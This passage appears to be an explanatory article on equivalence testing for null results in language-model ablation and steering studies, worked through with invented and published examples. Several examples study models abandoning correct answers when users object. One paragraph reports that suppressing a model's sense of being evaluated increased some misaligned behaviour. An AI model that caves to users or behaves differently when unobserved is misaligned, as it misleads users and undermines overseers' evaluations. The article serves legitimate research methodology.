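# Equivalence testing for null results in studies that edit language model components

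## Intervention studies and the ways a null result can arise

In an intervention study, researchers change something inside a language model and measure whether its output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations, use these studies to find out which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. Often they get a null result, which is a measured effect that they cannot distinguish from zero. The part they changed may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the study may have been unable to show that it matters.

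### What researchers change inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. The numbers it computes while processing a particular text are its activations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which each component takes its input from the residual stream, a shared channel running through the whole model, and adds its result back. The components are attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which transform each position separately.

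Researchers also study directions, which are lines in the space of possible activations along which some property seems to vary. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a user who disputed its answer. To find a direction, they took the difference between the average activations before the model gave way and the average before it held firm.

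Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which overwrites the component's activations with zeros, from mean ablation, which overwrites them with their average over a dataset. They find the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

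h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the activation, d is the direction scaled to length one, and h · d is how far h extends along d. The part of h at right angles to d does not change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a variant that subtracts only the deviation from the average along d, h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d, where μ is the mean activation. This sets every activation to the average position along d, much as mean ablation sets a component's output to its average.

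Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and writes them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the saved activations carried information about the landmark. Steering adds a direction d to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. A weight edit changes the model itself, so it applies to every later input. For example, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) removed a direction from every weight matrix that feeds the residual stream, so the model could no longer produce any activation along it.

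These interventions test different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity, so a null result from it leaves open whether adding the same direction would produce the behaviour.

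### An invented example and its statistics

In an invented study, a researcher has 400 factual questions that a model answers correctly. Each prompt contains the question, the model's correct answer and a user's mistaken objection. The model replies to each prompt twice, once unmodified and once with a candidate direction removed at every layer. It always picks the most probable next token, so a rerun would give the same replies. A grader records whether each reply maintains the correct answer.

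| | Gives up the answer with removal | Keeps the answer with removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the answer untouched | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Keeps the answer untouched | 18 | 302 | 320 |
| Total | 76 | 324 | 400 |

The effect estimate is the rate with removal, 19 percent, minus the rate without it, 20 percent, which gives −1.0 percentage points. Both conditions use the same prompts, so only the 40 prompts whose outcome changed contribute to the estimate.

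The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new prompts of the same kind. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, it is √(22 + 18 − (18 − 22)²/400) / 400, or about 1.6 points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −4.1 to +2.1 points. About 95 percent of intervals built this way contain the true effect.

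The p-value, about 0.53 here, is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were exactly zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which for this calculation is the same as the 95 percent interval excluding zero. A p-value of 0.53 does not mean there is a 53 percent chance that the direction does nothing, and it puts no limit on how large the effect might be. The interval does provide a limit, but it still includes a drop of four points, a fifth of the original rate.

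### What researchers conclude from null results

One conclusion drawn from a null result is that a component has no role in a behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil ran a real study much like the invented one. They counted "flips", replies that switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the flip rate by 4.8 points, with an interval from −8.3 to −1.2. They reported that the same procedure "moves nothing" in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the estimated change was −2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1. That interval contains −4.8, so the smaller model may have responded just as strongly. Their null result in Llama-3.1-8B is better supported. The estimated change was +1.4 points, and the interval, from −2.0 to +4.8, excludes a fall of 4.8 points but not a fall of one or two.

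Aamir and Bin Adil also use the weaker null to support their positive finding. They treat Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control, taking its lack of response to show that the procedure does not disturb every model it is applied to. But the two Qwen effects differ by 2.7 points, and the widths of the intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 points for that difference, so the data do not show that the two models respond differently.

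A null result can also contradict an earlier finding. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) attributed in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt, to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the heads that scored highest for a rival mechanism. In models above one billion parameters, accuracy on tasks taught with ten examples fell about as much as when they removed random heads. But induction heads still mattered more than the rival heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is the improvement in prediction between an early and a late point in a text. Yin and Steinhardt note that the null result applies to only one of these two measures, although both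 are called in-context learning.

Some studies also use a null result to claim that an edit has no side effects. *MetaSteer* (2026), which trains a small set of additional weights to steer a model, includes a benchmark comparison to verify that the method causes no "significant performance degradation". If "significant" is meant statistically, a test on a small enough benchmark will nearly always find no significant degradation. There is also good reason to expect some degradation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and found that side effects were common. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that, for methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grow as the steering becomes more effective.

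Developers also use interventions in safety assessments. A LessWrong post, *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and saw modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. If the behaviour had not changed, readers might have been reassured, even though the inhibition could have failed.

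### Six explanations for an unchanged result

Researchers usually want a null result to mean that any effect is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this. With enough data, it will count even a negligible effect as significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes of its more than eleven thousand paired trials. The claim requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researcher set beforehand. A successful test supports what *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a bounded absence, meaning that any effect is smaller than the stated limit under the conditions of the test.

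A study with too little data can also appear to show no effect. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail silently, control comparisons on 114 pairs each gave differences of less than three points. The minimum detectable effects, the smallest true effects that the design would find 80 percent of the time, were 17 to 19 points, so the paper does not interpret its null results as equivalence.

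A null result can arise because the intervention did not take place as intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that existing code for zeroing single attention heads in GPT-2 small acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it deleted a slice of the mixture instead of a head. Effects measured with this code had almost no correlation with those from a corrected version (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Tagliabue and colleagues checked their own removals and found that some variants reduced the activation along the target direction by only about 40 percent. The researcher can also intervene in the wrong place. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that steering at layer 18, on the final token, had no effect, and leaves open whether other layers or positions would have worked.

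An intervention can also be implemented correctly and still be too weak to remove the information it targets. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction used by a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. A new probe trained on what remained recovered the original accuracy, so the information was still there. On two tasks that require a small model to keep track of a running state, removing the single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9 percent, which looks like a null result. Jiang then removed the directions that successive new probes found, up to 100 of them. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated under 4 percent.

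A null result can also arise because the outcome had no room to change. Tagliabue and colleagues removed a direction associated with pain from 25 models and saw no change in 24 of them. But the untouched models showed no distress, so there was no expression of it to remove, and the researchers concede that the null is less informative than they would like. Scores near the ends of a scale cause the same problem. In Huang's study, the model got 0 percent of arithmetic problems right and 99.5 percent of copying problems. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and on copying the model could lose much of its confidence without changing an answer. In both cases, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer still changed. In the invented study, a model that gave up only 4 of its 400 answers could not have improved by more than one percentage point.

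An edit can produce a null result because other components compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling one at a time shows no effect, and both look irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup may be inactive until it is needed, so tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish it from a component that does nothing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) ran into this problem in a preliminary check, where removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, and so relied on adding features.

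General damage is the least obvious of the six because the intervention has real effects that cancel out. In the invented example, the model gave up its answer on 18 prompts after the removal but not before. If those replies were garbled and the grader counted garbled text as giving up, then removing the direction lowered the measure by 5.5 points, by making the model firmer on 22 prompts, and damage raised it by 4.5. The researcher would see a change of −1.0 points and report no effect. Damage can push a measure in either direction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from a long text.

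Each explanation for a null result has its own remedy, and a check that rules out one may not rule out the others. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies, while the rate of the behaviour under study barely changed, from 21 to 19. The changed wording is good evidence that the removal took place, but it does not show that 50 replies were enough to detect an effect on the behaviour.

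| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| No effect worth caring about | An equivalence test, with limits set before the data are in |
| Too little data | A calculation, before the study, of the smallest effect it could detect, and enough prompts to match |
| Intervention absent or too weak | A delivery check: measurements showing that the intended internal change took place |
| Outcome unable to move | A starting rate away from 0 and 100 percent, a finer measure, and a positive control, meaning an intervention expected to change the outcome |
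| Compensation by other components | Joint removal of suspected backups, or a narrower conclusion |
| General damage | A tested limit on losses at unrelated tasks, and a matched random control, meaning an arbitrary intervention of the same kind and size |

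## How to test for the absence of an effect

When a researcher cannot reject an effect of zero, many other effects are also consistent with the data. The invented study's estimate of −1.0 points is halfway between zero and −2, so a true effect of −2 points fits the data as well as no effect does.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect also favours weak studies. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, a researcher would miss a true three-point fall about half the time. With 100 prompts the standard error would double, and the researcher would miss the same fall more than 80 percent of the time.

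Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles. In almost all of them, researchers had inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result. This mistake is still common, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

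### Why high power does not rescue a non-significant result

An obvious fix is to accept a non-significant result as evidence of no effect only when the study had high power, meaning a high probability of detecting an effect large enough to matter. Drug researchers once used this rule to judge whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream equally well. They declared the formulations equivalent if the difference was not significant and the estimated power to detect an important difference was at least 80 percent.

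Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this rule behaves illogically, because a more precise estimate can prevent a researcher from declaring equivalence. Suppose a difference of 20 units would matter and a small study estimates a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the researcher declares equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the researcher cannot declare equivalence, even though the evidence that the difference is well below 20 is stronger.

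The rule's error rate also rises with sample size. Schuirmann calculated the maximum chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference was large enough to matter. It was 6.0 percent for a study of about 12 people and 9.6 percent for a larger one, and it approaches 20 percent as studies grow.

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative was to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes an effect large enough to matter, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. If M is the equivalence margin, which the researcher sets from the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data, the hypotheses are:

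Null: effect ≤ −M or effect ≥ +M

Alternative: −M < effect < +M

The null has two parts, so the researcher runs two one-sided tests, a procedure usually shortened to TOST. With E for the estimate and SE for its standard error, the statistics are:

z_L = (E + M) / SE

z_U = (E − M) / SE

A large positive z_L is evidence against an effect at or below −M, and a large negative z_U is evidence against an effect at or above +M. With each test at the 5 percent level, the researcher rejects the lower part of the null hypothesis if z_L is at least 1.645 and the upper part if z_U is at most −1.645. Equivalence requires both rejections, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Many papers report only that one.

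TOST needs no correction for running two tests. Corrections are usually needed because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, but TOST declares equivalence only when both tests reject. Suppose the true effect is −4 points, the margin is 3, and each test is run at the 5 percent level. To declare equivalence wrongly, the researcher has to reject the true hypothesis that the effect is −3 or lower, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring the upper test to reject as well cannot raise that rate.

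In Schuirmann's example, TOST reverses both conclusions. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a difference of 20 when the standard error is 6, but it easily excludes that difference when the standard error is 2.

### The same test as an interval

A researcher can also run TOST by looking at a confidence interval. The lower test rejects when (E + M) / SE ≥ 1.645. Multiplying by SE and rearranging gives:

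E − 1.645 SE ≥ −M

The upper test rejects when (E − M) / SE ≤ −1.645, which rearranges to:

E + 1.645 SE ≤ +M

The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90 percent confidence interval. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the interval lies inside the margin. The confidence level is 90 percent because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail. In general, tests at significance level α correspond to a confidence interval at level 1 − 2α.

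The proof assumes that the interval leaves 5 percent in each tail. An interval with 2 percent in one tail and 8 percent in the other would still be a 90 percent interval, but the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 8 percent.

Drug regulators use the interval form. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts two formulations as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the blood lies between 80 and 125 percent.

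### The calculation for 400 prompts

Suppose instead that the unmodified model in the invented study still abandons 80 of its 400 correct answers, but abandons 78 with the direction removed. On 17 prompts it abandons the correct answer only with the direction removed, and on 19 only with the direction intact. The estimate is (17 − 19) / 400, or −0.5 percentage points. The standard error is √(17 + 19 − (17 − 19)²/400) / 400, or 1.5 percentage points, and the 90 percent interval runs from −2.97 to +1.97 percentage points.

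| Margin | Lower test | Upper test | TOST p-value | 90 percent interval inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | z = 1.67, p = 0.048 | z = −2.33, p = 0.010 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 2 points | z = 1.00, p = 0.159 | z = −1.67, p = 0.048 | 0.159 | No |

The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the interval. If the margin was 3 points, the result supports the claim that removing this direction changes the rate of giving up by less than 3 points, for this model and this kind of prompt. If the margin was 2 points, the study is inconclusive.

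Even the 3-point result passes only narrowly. If one more prompt had changed from giving up to holding firm, the p-value would have been 0.069. The standard error above comes from the observed changes. A score test instead uses the standard error that would apply if the true effect were exactly −3 points, and it gives a p-value of 0.053. When a result is this close to the threshold, the researcher should test more prompts, and should specify the exact test before collecting them.

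The calculation also depends on whether the measurements are paired or independent, and Lakens gives a formula for each. Using the independent formula here would be a serious mistake. It treats the two conditions as unrelated groups of 400 prompts, which raises the standard error to 2.8 points and widens the interval to between −5.1 and +4.1.

### Why some authors ask for a 95 percent interval

Some authors declare equivalence only if the 95 percent interval lies inside the margin. *Trials to assess equivalence*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that this means running each one-sided test at 2.5 percent instead of 5. One argument for the stricter rule is that it matches an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which also leaves 2.5 percent in each tail, so readers can use one interval to test for both a difference and equivalence. Another is that a 5 percent chance of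 wrongly declaring equivalence may be too high if a developer will rely on the result to call an edit harmless.

Requiring the 95 percent interval to fit inside the margin takes more data or a wider margin. In the example, this interval runs from −3.44 to +2.44, so it extends beyond the 3-point margin. With the same proportions of changed answers, the researcher would have needed about 550 prompts instead of 400. A study planned to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true effect is zero would need about 23 percent more prompts, according to Lakens's formula.

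Readers also have to check which kind of 95 percent interval a paper reports. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe 95 percent intervals that match equivalence tests at the 5 percent level, and some software displays intervals of this kind. An example in Minitab's *Confidence intervals in equivalence testing* has an estimate of 1.28, a standard error of 0.52 and a "95% CI" from 0 to 2.19. The upper end is that of an ordinary 90 percent interval, but the lower end is extended from 0.36 to 0. In the invented study, an interval built this way would run from −2.97 to +1.97. Because it would be labeled 95 percent, it would appear to meet the stricter standard, although each test was run at the 5 percent level.

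### Four possible outcomes

A study can use the same data to test for a difference from zero and for equivalence. Lakens compares the 95 percent interval with zero and the 90 percent interval with the equivalence margin, then combines the results into four possible outcomes. The table applies both tests to four versions of the invented study, all with a margin of 3 points.

| Estimate (standard error) | 90 percent interval | 95 percent interval | Differs from zero? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
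|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (1.5) | −2.97 to +1.97 | −3.44 to +2.44 | No | Yes | Any effect is smaller than 3 points |
| −1.2 (0.5) | −2.0 to −0.4 | −2.2 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| −5.0 (1.5) | −7.5 to −2.5 | −7.9 to −2.1 | Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| −1.0 (1.6) | −3.6 to +1.6 | −4.1 to +2.1 | No | No | Inconclusive |

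The last row is the original version of the study, whose data cannot exclude a fall of 3 points.

The second row would take about 3,600 prompts. Studies of language models can easily use that many, so real but negligible effects will be common, and a researcher who ran only a significance test could not tell them from effects that matter.

The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* shows how the same estimate can lead to different conclusions at different sample sizes. In its example, researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this does not alter their mood. The mood scores differ by −0.32, and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same difference, the researchers can reject both an effect of zero (p = 0.003) and any effect beyond the margin (p = 0.048).

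In the third row, the researcher has shown that an effect exists but not that it exceeds the margin. Showing that would require what the chapter calls a minimum effect test, in which the whole interval must lie beyond −3. The chapter also recommends stating the margin wherever a paper claims equivalence, including in the abstract. It advises against phrases such as "no effect", because a true effect smaller than the margin remains possible.

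### A published ablation criterion

Lakens's 2017 paper brought the drug researchers' method to a wider audience. Earlier attempts to interest psychologists had mostly failed, partly, Lakens thought, because researchers lacked convenient software and guidance on choosing a margin. Lakens supplied a spreadsheet and a software package, and suggested that researchers with no better way to choose a margin could use the smallest effect they had the resources to detect. A fuller tutorial, *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, followed in 2018. Researchers who study the internals of language models still often treat a non-significant result as evidence that an effect is absent, sometimes with additional safeguards.

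Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features inside language models that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They zeroed the features that responded more strongly to ungrammatical sentences than to matching grammatical ones. For comparison, they also zeroed random sets of features of the same size.

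If the chosen features detect violations specifically, removing them should not change the probabilities that the model gives to grammatical sentences. Hardy and Padó counted this criterion as met if the effect on these sentences did not differ significantly from the effect of the random removal and the average change in a sentence's log-likelihood was smaller than 0.05. A change of 0.05 corresponds to a change of about 5 percent in the sentence's probability.

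On its own, the first condition would have the same weakness as any non-significant result, and a strict significance threshold makes it weaker. Hardy and Padó ran many tests, so they lowered the threshold to 0.00025 to avoid false claims of a difference. But this criterion is used to claim that there is no difference, and a lower threshold makes that easier to claim.

The tolerance of 0.05 compensates for much of this. Hardy and Padó report GPT-2's results for 13 grammatical phenomena, each at the layer that met the most criteria. For island effects (limits on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about), removing the features lowered the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.01 for the random removal. A drop of 0.73 roughly halves a sentence's probability. The difference between the two removals was not significant, so island effects would have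 passed under the first condition alone. The tolerance correctly prevented this, as it did for three other phenomena.

The tolerance applies only to the estimate and ignores its uncertainty, so it is not an equivalence test. If the true change were exactly 0.05, the estimate would fall under the limit about half the time. With TOST, that error would occur at most 5 percent of the time.

Combining the tolerance with a significance test also causes the opposite error, since a tiny difference fails if it is significant. For irregular word forms, the average change was 0.016 after the targeted removal and 0.029 after the random one. Both are well inside the tolerance, but the phenomenon failed the criterion because the difference between them was significant. It met the study's other two criteria, so it might have been fully confirmed with an equivalence test. Two more phenomena failed this criterion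 for the same reason.

Hardy and Padó's main conclusion is that there is little support for dedicated detectors of grammatical violations, because hardly any phenomenon met all three criteria. A criterion that failed phenomena over negligible differences could have contributed to this result, though many of the changes it detected were large. A criterion that was too easy to pass cannot explain it.

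### An equivalence test in language model evaluation

Companies that offer language models over the internet often reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely next tokens. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses TOST to examine whether this truncation distorts a measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the equivalence margin was 0.02 in average calibration error. The observed differences were at most 0.00006, and all four comparisons passed the test.

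A second set of comparisons covered three changes to the measurement procedure on 198 difficult science questions, with a margin of 0.015 on a different accuracy score. All three results were inconclusive. One of the changes was to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The interval for that change excluded zero but did not fit inside the margin, which is the third outcome in the table above. The result is labeled "inconclusive" even though the direction of the effect was clear.

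Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, describes what appears to be the same truncation experiment and says that TOST served to "actually prove the effect is zero". TOST cannot prove that, but it did show that the effect on this measure was smaller than 0.02 for multiple-choice questions. The conditions matter, since Sneiderman also found that in open-ended text, with the 20 most likely tokens visible, about one position in five lost more than 1 percent of its probability.

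### Bayesian alternatives

Researchers use two Bayesian methods to argue that an effect is absent. Both start from a prior, a distribution describing which effects are plausible before seeing the data, and update it using the data.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Usually one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other assigns probabilities to a range of possible effects. For the 400-prompt result, if the alternative is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the data are 2.1 times as probable under zero effect as under the alternative. This is weak evidence for zero effect, but a non-significant p-value cannot provide any.

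A Bayes factor measures on a continuous scale how strongly the data support either hypothesis over the other, so a value near 1 means they give little evidence either way. It also suits a theory that predicts an effect of exactly zero. Its weakness is that it depends on how the alternative is specified. If the alternative's standard deviation is 10 points instead of 3, the same data favour zero by 6.4 to 1, because the alternative now gives more weight to large effects that did not occur.

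In ablation studies, an effect of exactly zero is seldom plausible, because removing part of a model's activations usually changes something, if only slightly. In the second row of the table of outcomes, where the estimate is −1.2 points and the standard error is 0.5, a Bayes factor with the 3-point alternative favours an effect by 2.7 to 1, while TOST shows that the effect is smaller than 3 points. Both results are correct, but TOST is more relevant to most ablation studies, because researchers usually run them to find out whether an effect is large enough to matter.

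The other Bayesian method, the region of practical equivalence, is much closer to TOST. The researcher sets a margin as in TOST, combines the prior with the data, and checks whether an interval of the most credible effects lies inside the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* notes that with a flat prior and the same interval width, the two procedures give identical results.

This approach lets a researcher state the conclusion as a probability. With a flat prior, the 400-prompt result implies a 94 percent probability that the effect lies within 3 points of zero. A researcher can also include earlier evidence, which helps most when data are scarce. But the choice of prior can change the conclusion. With a flat prior, the 95 percent interval runs from −3.44 to +2.44, which extends beyond the 3-point margin. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2 points,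 the interval narrows to between −2.67 and +2.03, which lies within the margin. A reader could fairly object that the researcher had assumed part of the conclusion, so the researcher needs to justify the prior and check how much the result depends on it.

The interval width also needs a justification. According to the chapter, the method does not determine it. One Bayesian textbook uses 95 percent, while another suggests 67, 89 and 97 percent because prime numbers are easy to remember. A researcher who wants to limit how often such conclusions are wrong must calculate their error rate, often by simulation. TOST controls that rate directly, so it is the better default for a study that must reach a conclusion. Lakens recommends also reporting Bayesian results, since they answer a different question.

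Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objects to the usual significance tests on other grounds, arguing that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so the analysis should include how serious each possible mistake would be. Lindley shows that including this can lead to a seriously different answer. The argument is strong when an ablation result will guide an action. An interpretability researcher who wrongly dismisses a direction might spend a few weeks on misdirected work, whereas a developer who wrongly judges an edit harmless might release a damaged model. A fixed 5 percent error rate treats these mistakes alike, unless the researcher chooses a stricter level or a narrower margin for the second.

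## How to choose the smallest effect of interest

A researcher can declare almost any ablation negligible by choosing a wide enough margin. The original version of the invented study was inconclusive at a margin of 3 points but would pass the equivalence test at a margin of 4. Researchers cannot determine the right margin from the data, because it depends on which effects matter for the research question.

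A margin supports a stronger conclusion when researchers explain why a smaller effect would not matter, rather than only why it would be hard to detect. Many researchers give no reason for their margin. In *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review of 122 psychology studies that used equivalence tests, only 23 of which justified the margin.

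### Practical consequences

The strongest justification for a margin is that no smaller effect would change what anyone should do. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, so a programme that costs $20 per person per year is worth running only if it spares each person at least half a day of irritation a year. Any smaller benefit, even if real, is negligible for that decision.

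A developer can do the same calculation for an edit to a model. Suppose an edit saves a company $2,000 a month but may make the model give up correct answers more often when users dispute them. Users dispute 100,000 correct answers a month, and each one the model gives up costs $1 in extra support. If the model gave up 2,000 more answers a month, a rise of 2 percentage points, the extra cost would cancel the savings. The margin for a rise is therefore 2 points, and a fall needs no limit because it would be a benefit.

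When researchers can't easily put a practical value on an effect, they can ask people what difference they notice. In one study that the chapter describes, people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", scores changed by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which suggests a margin of about 0.3. An interpretability researcher who scores replies for firmness could similarly find the smallest difference in score at which readers call one reply slightly firmer than another.

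How useful these margins are depends on how well the measured outcome predicts the practical one. The developer's calculation assumes that the model gives up its answer as often with real users as it does on the 400 test prompts. Real users may object less bluntly or ask harder questions, so a 2-point rise on the test could correspond to a much larger or smaller rise in practice.

### Predictions of a theory

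Much interpretability research has no immediate practical consequence, but it often tests a theory, and a theory may imply a minimum effect. The chapter's example is a theory that women's faces redden at the fertile point of their cycle to attract men, which can work only if men can see the change. Researchers measured a real increase in redness, but it was too small to see with the naked eye, so they rejected the theory.

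Theories about model components rarely predict an exact number, but some imply a rough size. If a model gives up correct answers only through one direction, removing that direction should eliminate most of the behaviour. In the invented study, the unmodified model gives up 20 percent of its answers. A researcher could refute this theory by showing that removing the direction lowers that rate by less than 10 points, though the direction might still account for a fall of 5 points.

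Researchers who test someone else's theory often have to work out its prediction themselves. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied why language models fail at puzzles that take many exact steps. They argue that the models lose track of the puzzle's state. On a rival account, the models can do the task but prefer to reason too briefly. Guo and colleagues predicted that a prompt encouraging longer reasoning would raise accuracy by more than 10 points if the rival account were right, and by less than 2 points if their own were. They extrapolated these thresholds themselves, and nobody defending the rival account had proposed them. Across twelve models, the prompt raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

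Guo and colleagues then tested whether the prompt's effect was equivalent to zero, with a margin of 5 points. They had also set a 5-point gain as the threshold for supporting the rival account in a separate experiment, where they trained a model on solutions of ideal length. They concede that equivalence at this margin is compatible with an effect at the threshold. Strictly, passing the test rejects an effect of 5 points or more, but an effect of 4.9 points would still count as negligible.

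The threshold is also imprecise. Guo and colleagues based it on the benefit of telling a model how many steps the solution needs, which averaged 5.7 points but ranged from 3.6 to 6.9 across models. For the model that gained 3.6 points, the whole benefit would count as negligible under a 5-point margin. A 5-point margin is narrow enough to reject the rival prediction of more than 10 points, but Guo and colleagues needed a 2-point margin to support their own prediction.

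### A fraction of a known effect

If neither consequences nor theory supplies a number, a researcher can compare the intervention with one whose effect is known. Drug researchers do this with a two-step method in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one. These trials often have no placebo group, because withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. If the margin (how much worse the new drug is allowed to be) were larger than the established drug's whole benefit, a useless drug could pass.

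Researchers first estimate the established drug's whole effect from earlier trials against placebo. Suppose it prevented 12 strokes per 1,000 patients, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 16. Researchers usually take the end of the interval nearest zero, here 8, because they can be fairly confident that the drug prevents at least that many. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this number M1.

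The second step is to decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. This is a medical judgement, and a common choice is half, which gives a margin of 4 strokes per 1,000. The agency calls this margin M2. The method assumes that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones.

In an ablation study, the known effect can come from any intervention that reliably changes the same outcome. The researcher takes a cautious estimate of that effect, then decides what fraction of it would be too small to matter. If the fraction is half and the equivalence test passes, the researcher can conclude that the ablation has less than half the effect of the known intervention.

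The choice of margin can change the result of an equivalence test. Aamir and Bin Adil contrasted a 4.8-point effect in Qwen2.5-7B with null results in two other models. Converted to 90 percent intervals, those null results run from about −1.5 to +4.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from −5.5 to +1.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only the Llama result passes with a margin of 4.8 points, and neither passes with half that margin, 2.4 points.

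A drug researcher, however, would start from the end of that effect's interval nearest zero, a cautious estimate of 1.2 points rather than 4.8. Half of that is 0.6 points, and neither null result comes close to excluding an effect that small. The comparison also assumes that an effect in one model is a fair guide to the effect in another. The 4.8-point fall was about 27 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's original rate, so the same proportional effect would be 9.6 points in a model that switched twice as often.

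The two-step method also shows a problem in a study with much more precise data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five ways for a mixture-of-experts model to choose which few of its many small subnetworks process each token. The outcome was the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. All ten pairs passed the equivalence test with the study's margin of 0.03, but only five passed with a margin of 0.02. The largest difference was 0.023, and its 90 percent interval reached −0.030, which equals the study's margin after rounding.

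Ternovtsii and Bilak give two reasons for choosing a margin of 0.03. Training one design twice from different random starting points changed its loss by 0.013, and a standard router, the usual mechanism for choosing subnetworks, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five designs. They treat the standard router as clearly different, yet its advantage is only 0.003 larger than a difference they would call negligible. The 90 percent interval for that advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041, so the true advantage could be smaller than the margin. With a margin of half the estimated advantage, about 0.017, only four pairs of designs would pass the equivalence test. The five designs perform similarly, but whether they count as equivalent depends on whether the margin is 0.02 or 0.03, and neither reason settles that choice.

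### What an earlier study could have detected

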